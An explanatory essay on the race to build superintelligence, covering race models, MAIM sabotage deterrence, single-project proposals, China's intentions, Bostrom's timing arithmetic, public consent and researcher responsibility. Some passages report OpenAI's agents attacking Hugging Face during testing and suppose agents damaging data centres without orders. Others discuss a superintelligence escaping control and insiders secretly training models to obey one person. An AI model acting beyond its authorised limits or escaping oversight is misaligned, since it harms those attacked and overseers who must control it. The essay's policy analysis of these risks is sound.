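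A fair estimate of the chances of success would count every programme of this kind that was started, including those that failed. The nearest thing to such a count is a database of more than 16,000 large projects, from dams to computer systems, described in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner. Only 8.5 percent met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Most of those projects used technology that engineers already understood. However, a project can miss its cost or time target and still succeed, as the Manhattan Project did.

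## One project or several: races, sabotage and concentrated power

The number of teams working on superintelligence at once would depend on whether private companies, a national project or an international project builds it. Several teams would each have a reason to hurry and take risks, but if there is only one, the people who run it may become too powerful for anyone else to resist.

### A race in which caution costs speed

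*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the danger when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended, whatever precautions the other teams took.

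Three more numbers describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- e is their hostility. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- µ is the importance of capability. The model draws each team's c at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, cutting precautions helps a team less.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

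Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Each extra win is worth about 0.9, so it gains about 0.009. But its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same. They stop when the gain and the cost are equal, at a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. In general, when teams know nobody's capability, they settle at

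s = µ ÷ (e × n), or at 1 if the result is higher

Both teams would be better off if they had stayed careful. With total safety, each could expect a payoff of 0.5, but at a safety level of 0.5 each can expect only 0.25. A promise to be careful would not hold by itself, because a team whose rival took every precaution would still do best to lower its own safety to about 0.82.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

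| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more hostility makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. But extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With the relative importance of capability at µ = 6 and hostility at e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

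Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Suppose two hostile teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The leader will lower its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, because its rival could then catch up only by taking no precautions. If the leading American companies are only months apart, as Amodei says, their precautions would be weak in this model.

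If companies published comparable perplexity scores, as OpenAI wants, each would know how close its rivals were. According to the model, that could make things worse unless the scores came with an enforced limit. But the model's teams learn only about capability and have no agreements to be careful. Inspectors who checked precautions could help teams keep such an agreement.

The results also depend on assuming that the first AI is so powerful that coming second is worth nothing in itself, that every precaution slows a team down, and that no team can decide against building. If customers prefer safer models, as Amodei hopes, some precautions put a company at little disadvantage. If rivals can soon catch up with the winner, teams have less reason to take risks to be first. The percentages therefore can't serve as forecasts, but the model explains how teams that all want to avoid a disaster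 can still make one likely.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and, in most cases, encouraging them to merge.

### When the case for racing becomes a case against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two beliefs behind the case for an American race to superintelligence imply that such a race would be extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either belief.

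The danger of war comes from the threat to nuclear deterrence. If China believed an American superintelligence would soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

China might not launch such an attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but the race would then be too close to leave either side time for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States uses its lead to work on alignment, because a lead long enough for that might also be long enough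 to provoke an attack.

A superintelligence that could give one state a decisive advantage would also be more likely to escape that state's control. Only a very rapid leap in ability would be likely to give such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene. A rapid leap would also leave researchers the least time to find new methods of control. And if a machine could defeat every other country's armed forces, its owner's forces probably couldn't stop it.

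A superintelligence that obeys its operators could still endanger democracy. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. If they built it in secret and in a hurry, the public would also have little chance to set limits on them.

Leaders may still choose to build a superintelligence despite these dangers. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse that choice.

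Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs for the state making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the paper's own table swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts its definition of a trust dilemma. The numbers here follow the definition.)

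If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if it races. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With payoffs like these, inspections could miss a lot and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If a government valued that at 9, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint, and at 11 it would race whatever its rival did. The hostile teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are in a similar position, because each gains by cutting precautions even when the other is careful. President Trump's public statements suggest that he puts a high value on winning. Diplomats would have to persuade leaders that winning alone is dangerous, as well as reassure them that the other side won't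 cheat.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI by its enormous data centres, and so could check on it without learning much about a country's other military secrets. This has become harder to believe because the companies with the largest data centres use them both to train frontier models and to serve customers, and the models they sell are steps towards the superintelligence they want to build.

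### Losing the race, fighting over it or losing control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also conclude that racing is a mistake, but they don't assume that governments understand superintelligence. They warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of the winner's AI. They put less weight on concentrated power, but note that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

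They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But states have taken such risks before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and an obvious intelligence explosion in one country could change the other's mind.

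War could also start in less direct ways. Satellites can't measure how capable a model is the way they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing that they would win. One side might already have hacked the other's systems undetected. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. A race would also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

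How dangerous all this is depends partly on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it. In a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, states have much less military reason to race, and their rivals have much less reason to strike first. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence would remain, because it could do enormous harm even if it couldn't defeat nuclear deterrence.

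Careful developers may also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one can go ahead alone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, but that could change as training gets cheaper.

Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so they rely less than Katzke and Futerman on a treaty restricting development. They put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. A country that learned how to align a superintelligence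 would have a similar reason to tell its rivals, but it would hesitate if the method also made models more capable.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Another proposal is to make a bid for dominance too risky to attempt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

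Under MAIM, each major power watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to disable any that might soon give one country control of a superintelligence. A state would have reason to act whether it expected its rival to use the superintelligence or to lose control of it. The state could begin with spying and cyberattacks, then corrupt a model during training. Barnett and Scher list destroying data centres and chip supply chains among the most extreme steps.

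Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM calls for action before a rival's project is complete, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, begin with mild steps, and develop inspections that could later support a treaty. Above all, they want to deter full recursive self-improvement, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

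Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to attack a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, so it is better to have rules. This is a good reply to critics who blame MAIM for dangers that any race would create. But MAIM could still make those dangers worse if it encouraged governments to prepare attacks they couldn't aim or time well.

### Knowing when to strike

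The threat works only if a government can tell what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that, without further work, MAIM's reliance on mutual observation could undermine its logic and stability.

That work would be hard. In 2026, even from inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI had sped up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside whether AI had taken over the research completely. It might steal better data than METR saw, but it would also have to consider whether the target had planted false information.

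Even a good warning system could give mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given month that a rival has started full recursive self-improvement. Analysts would detect it 90 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the months when nothing had happened. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16 percent

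so about five alarms in six would be false. A government could respond to a false alarm with a question or an inspection, but couldn't take back a missile.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of full self-improvement and superintelligence, which is enough time for rivals to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact trigger. The United States has never said precisely how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. However, a power outage is easy to notice, while a government might have no comparable sign that AI had begun to improve itself.

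Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would change a rival's plans. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either side could get far enough ahead to need stopping when the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A government might therefore carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down.

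That protection could itself be provocative. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a state's decision to harden its data centres and refuse talks as evidence of hostile intent. But Harris and Harris want the United States to build a heavily protected data centre partly to keep out thieves, and a rival couldn't easily tell whether the protection was meant to prevent theft or to shield a hostile project.

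Mazarr raises the most serious objection to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't believable. If governments took it seriously anyway, each would study the other's laboratories with growing suspicion, and a misunderstanding could start a war. He adds that peace during the Cold War depended on both sides being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, while MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to disable.

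Accidents would make misunderstandings more likely. If American AI agents damaged a Chinese data centre without orders, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI, and make their computers and power grids harder to disable. He thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually, and at different times in different fields. Models' poor results on tests of judgement fit that prediction, but METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is a reason for caution. The promise not to attack would be most important, and hardest to keep, if AI did make a sudden leap.

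MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. It would be safest with reliable inspections, but governments that could agree on those could also use them to enforce a treaty.

### Should there be one Western project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their competing AGI projects. The merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the new project might still compete. It would also end any race to the top and remove the companies' reason to look for faults in each other's systems. Forethought thinks regulation could control much of the harmful racing without a merger.

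The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the companies' chips could lengthen the American lead and so give the project more time to pause. Berg and Ho's estimate suggests that this would give the largest project about a year's normal growth in compute. But the project might lose that time to bureaucracy, or China might merge its own projects in response. If American leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might also find it politically difficult to pause.

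In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger of American teams can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how China reacts. With two American teams and one Chinese team, µ = 1 and a hostility of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 33 percent if no team knows its own capability or the others'. If the American teams merge and nothing else changes, it falls to zero. But if the merger alarms China and hostility rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

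Security involves a similar trade-off. If each of three companies has an independent 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent. A single project would reduce the risk only if its own chance of theft were below 27 percent, and spies would try harder to get into it. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop terrorists and small states from stealing weights than to stop China, which has the most resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a merged project. The government could also protect several companies without merging them.

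Forethought's main worry about a single project is concentrated power. There might be nobody outside it with both the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. Someone inside could secretly train the models to obey a particular person, and no rival would be examining them. The project would also have less reason to sell its best services widely, so everyone else would have weaker tools to protect their interests. And it would probably work more closely with the government than several companies could, so one group might control both the project and the government.

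Law could restore some of the benefits of competition. For example, the project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. But the project would have no rivals to take its customers, so it could drop a promise to share its models as soon as the rules changed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the extreme possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

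Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, though it says it is very uncertain. That guess rests partly on its view that misaligned AI is less than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. A reader who puts that risk at 50 percent might accept much more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race, if merging the projects would slow it. Forethought later supported an international monopoly on developing AGI, which fits this reasoning because several governments would limit one another's control.

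Rising costs could reduce the number of competitors without forcing everyone into one project, according to the same analysis. Suppose training AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would each earn $125 billion, for a profit of $25 billion.

Forethought concludes that the number of projects matters less than how well people design and govern them. For example, several companies could need permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. The companies would stay separate, and the central body could still slow them all down, but it would need checks on its own power.

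### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of this argument assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. The public evidence for that is weak.

China's best-known official plans emphasise putting AI to use. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is meant to bring AI into science, industry, public services and daily life, and sets a target of more than 90 percent of people and organisations using the latest AI devices, agents or similar applications by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, and the Politburo called for attention to risks in the same statement. None of these texts sets a date for superintelligence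 or a budget for a crash programme to build it.

Recent scholarship mostly agrees. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls they would expect from something like the nuclear arms race, and say China's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which could gain from subsidies or lighter regulation if Washington fears China. Their warnings may still be true, but officials should look for evidence from people who have less to gain.

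Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Chinese experts also see long-term advantages in open models, which people abroad can download and build on. A country that expected a small lead to decide everything would have a strong reason to keep its best models secret.

Some evidence does suggest a race. Alibaba's roadmap ends with AI that improves itself, and Chinese companies can pursue that goal without an order from Beijing. The government could also be hiding a project or waiting to copy an American one, and public documents can't rule out either possibility. A shortage of advanced chips would also make a country look less ambitious than it was. Better evidence of a race would be the state taking control of the companies' chips, top researchers disappearing from public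 work, or leading laboratories suddenly refusing to publish.

The United States doesn't always act as if it is in a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell the powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if officials believed that a few months' lead would decide which country dominated the world.

China's intentions could change, partly in response to American policy. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States keeps insisting that there is a race, China may feel forced to join it. But American officials who assume that China will never race may be unprepared if it does. The clearest race so far is among American companies, which openly say that they are competing to build superintelligence. Congress could set limits to slow that race without a treaty, and schedule a review of them in case the evidence about China changes.

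## Do the gains justify the risk, and who may accept it for others?

A law that slowed the race to superintelligence would also delay any good that superintelligence could do. How much the delay matters depends partly on whose interests count. In one paper, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and put safety far ahead of speed. In another, he counted only people alive today and found that even a very dangerous project could be worth the risk.

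### Everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003) concludes in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. He concludes this even though advanced technology could let a huge number of people settle other parts of the universe and live happily there, and each year of delay means that some of them never live.

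He reasons that a delay loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If people could flourish for a billion years, waiting one year would lose a billionth of that time. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, or 10 million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to 10 million years to reduce the risk by that one point.

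Many people don't think a couple who decide against a third child have harmed that child, or that a settler who never exists has lost anything. If only people who already exist count, delay is much worse, because they can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom (2026) takes up that narrower view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics often make, because someone who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

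Let R be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, L the number if it works, and p the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it gives each person L years with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, an average of (1 − p) × L. That is more than R when

p < 1 − R/L

Bostrom sets R at 40, because life expectancy is about 73 and the average person is a little over 30. For L, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live on average for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

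This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years and on how much people value the distant ones. Bostrom's formulas give very different answers when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with extra years worth less to people who already have many | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with each year worth 3% less than the one before | 44% |
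| Only 20 extra years | 33% |
| Only 20 extra years, with each year worth 3% less | 15% |
| Only 2 extra years | 5% |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, building would pass every test in the table except the last. So people who agree with Hubinger about the danger can still disagree about whether to build, because some expect a cure for ageing and others expect better cancer drugs.

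The formula also assumes that the extra years require superintelligence. If narrower AI and ordinary research would eventually raise R to 700 years, the break-even risk would fall to 50 percent even with L at 1,400. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing from another source would justify a much longer wait.

A more basic problem is that the formula compares only averages. A plan that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years would pass, because the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. Bostrom defends the simple model by saying that it shows only what happens to life expectancy, and that his later models add other considerations, such as people's dislike of gambling with their lives. But he titled the simple model's table of results "Acceptable AI-risk", which invites readers to treat it as more than a calculation of life expectancy.

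### What a year's delay has to achieve

Governments and companies can also build superintelligence later, after more safety research. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today. If developers launch now, 80 percent of people survive on average. If they wait a year, 99.25 percent of people are still alive at the launch, so the same share survives overall if

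0.9925 × (1 − p) = 0.80

which gives a risk of 19.4 percent. The delay saves lives if a year of research cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Even that bar is slightly too high, because it assumes that an immediate launch would have saved all 62 million people. Some would have died in accidents or before the new treatments reached them.

Bostrom's model looks for the best length of delay. If the risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a steady rate r, the best delay in years is

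t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. Under the model, developers should launch immediately if the part in square brackets is 1 or less. Otherwise, they should wait until another year of safety work would save no more life than people would lose by waiting.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, because a constant rate of 2.5 percent gives people 40 more years on average. But most people alive today are fairly young, and their deaths are decades away. His model has about 200 million people dying in the first year of a delay, more than three times the real number. This simplification has a large effect on the answer, as the formula shows for a starting risk of 20 percent:

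| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The 11-year estimate is somewhat too long, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. With a death rate of 1 percent, the best delay is nearly nine years, which is far more than eight months. So someone who counts only living people and shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine could still support a long delay.

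In both columns, as Bostrom points out, the longest delays come when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting isn't worth the deaths, and if research reduces it very quickly, a short wait is enough. Nobody knows how to measure that rate for superintelligence, so we can't use the model to set a date.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom argues that safety researchers will learn fastest once they have a finished AGI to study. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress. He therefore recommends reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if the system stays under control while researchers study it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A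 developer would also need a lead over its rivals to have time to pause, and Bostrom notes that leads are now only a few months.

He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or move the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. He says the paper doesn't support any particular policy.

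In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper expected people to quote its surgery comparison in favour of speed and forget the caveats. The commenter also objected that living people care about more than their own healthy years, since they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think his narrow view is the whole truth and wanted to study one part of a complicated question. The objection still matters because it brings future generations back into the calculation through the wishes of people alive today.

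### One operation for everyone

A surgeon who is sure an operation will help still needs the patient's consent. The patient can ask about the risks, get a second opinion and refuse, without stopping anyone else from having the operation. The builders of a superintelligence would in effect operate on everyone at once, including people who had refused.

People's reasons to agree would also vary with age. Suppose a successful superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 8 years left would break even on life expectancy at a risk of 71 percent (1 − 8/28). A child with 70 years left would break even at 22 percent (1 − 70/90). At a risk of 50 percent, the launch would raise the older person's life expectancy and lower the child's.

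Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore wait less. This is a claim about what would be good for them, and they may not agree. In one study he cites, people who made decisions for hospital patients aged 80 and over underestimated how reluctant the patients were to trade time for health. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

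The people now deciding whether to build superintelligence may accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. AI companies also have a financial reason to accept risk. When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Nolan reported that its value could approach $2 trillion. If the project succeeds, its owners will receive a much larger share of the gains than most people, but everyone would share the losses from a catastrophe.

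Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because a single objector could block any decision. Requiring consent only for building superintelligence would also be one-sided, because a patient who dies waiting for a treatment that AI might have found hasn't agreed to the delay either.

Governments regularly let some people impose risks on others, as when they license nuclear power stations without asking each neighbour. This is acceptable because elected politicians set the rules, regulators keep the risk small, victims can claim compensation, and voters can change the policy later. Superintelligence fits these conditions badly. Nobody could compensate anyone after human extinction, Congress doesn't represent people in India, and a later government might be unable to switch the machine off. Ending a pause is easier than undoing a catastrophe, although Bostrom warns that a pause could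 become a permanent ban. Building superintelligence therefore needs a clearer public mandate than waiting does.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence goes further and makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for building superintelligence at all.

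### What people tell pollsters

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The question was about AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of how people view superintelligence.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine percent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

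Two other polls asked about AI more capable than people. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 percent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

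The wording of these questions matters. The institute's 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe, and the two groups would disagree if convincing proof appeared. A question that mentions proof of safety also makes caution seem to have no downside, whereas Gallup at least told people that safety rules might slow AI down. The institute and ControlAI both campaign for restrictions, so neither is neutral.

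The four polls asked different people at different times, so comparing them can't show how much the wording changed the answers. A pollster could measure this by randomly splitting one sample into three groups. The first would hear only about the danger, the second would also hear that a delay might hold up medical treatments, and the third would hear that China might go first. The pollster could also ask directly what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for ageing.

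All four polls predate the July 2026 attack, which may have changed opinions. A quick answer to a pollster is also much weaker than a patient's informed consent. Still, the companies can't cite any of these polls as evidence that the public has accepted the risk.

### "Someone else will"

Altman's 2015 email relied on the argument that someone else would build AI anyway, and many of the companies' staff still rely on it. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in his paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He observes that most people are reluctant to take this excuse seriously, but that anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it very hard to answer. He sees it as one of several arguments that people should distinguish from one another.

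One argument is that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover replies with a story about bandits, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists among his paper's main points. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that nobody noticed what he took. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

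A small contribution to a very large risk can still be serious. Suppose a race among ten equally important companies raises the risk of human extinction from 5 to 15 percent. Each company's share is one percentage point, or 83 million expected deaths. If a company has a thousand equally important researchers, each researcher's share is 83,000 expected deaths. By the same arithmetic, each researcher would also get a share of the lives that AI saved, so this calculation doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence.

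The other argument is that refusing to take the beans doesn't help the villagers if another bandit is waiting to take them. But this applies to AI only if a replacement company would build the same machine, at the same time and with the same care. One company's withdrawal would make a difference if it delayed the machine by a month or left rivals short of good researchers.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic's staff are racing because they think no rival would act as responsibly. Even if they are right, Anthropic could still increase the risk of catastrophe overall. This would happen if its influence on the industry lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, but the pressure it added as another strong competitor raised it by 3. To defend racing, the company therefore has to show that its influence lowers the risk by more than its competition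 raises it.

A refusal can also affect people who see it. In a passage quoted by Stafforini, Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A small example came in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two senior colleagues then publicly confirmed some of what he said. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

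Glover also worried that people would misuse the argument to excuse terrible behaviour, according to the Pomona notes. Staff at an AI company have an obvious incentive to do so, because the argument lets them keep a well-paid and interesting job. They can test the excuse by asking whether they would accept it from a rival.

Some people think consequences aren't all that matters. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) raises the objection that an unfair act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. Someone who takes this view could say that endangering people without their consent is wrong even if another company is ready to do it, just as courts don't excuse a hired killer because another was available.

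### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought someone else would build the bomb. In a passage that Miller (2005) reproduces, he recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was for the Allies to have one and threaten to retaliate. He never meant them to use it, even against Germany.

At a dinner in March 1944, Joseph Rotblat was shocked to hear General Groves say that the real purpose of the Manhattan Project was to subdue the Russians. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that German scientists would find a shortcut. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project long before. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he decided that his presence was "no longer justified", and resigned.

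In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) described why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers.

His departure didn't stop the bomb, which the army tested about seven months later. It could hardly influence his colleagues either, because the American authorities told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth. But he later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger, and he and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

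The argument that anyone who quit would be replaced was strong at Los Alamos, where thousands of people worked and the government could hire more. That doesn't mean Rotblat was wrong to leave. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and he left when he learned it had abandoned the project. Staff who build AI because a less careful rival is close behind could likewise decide what evidence would make them stop. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could check that promise much more easily if the company named the test results that would convince it.

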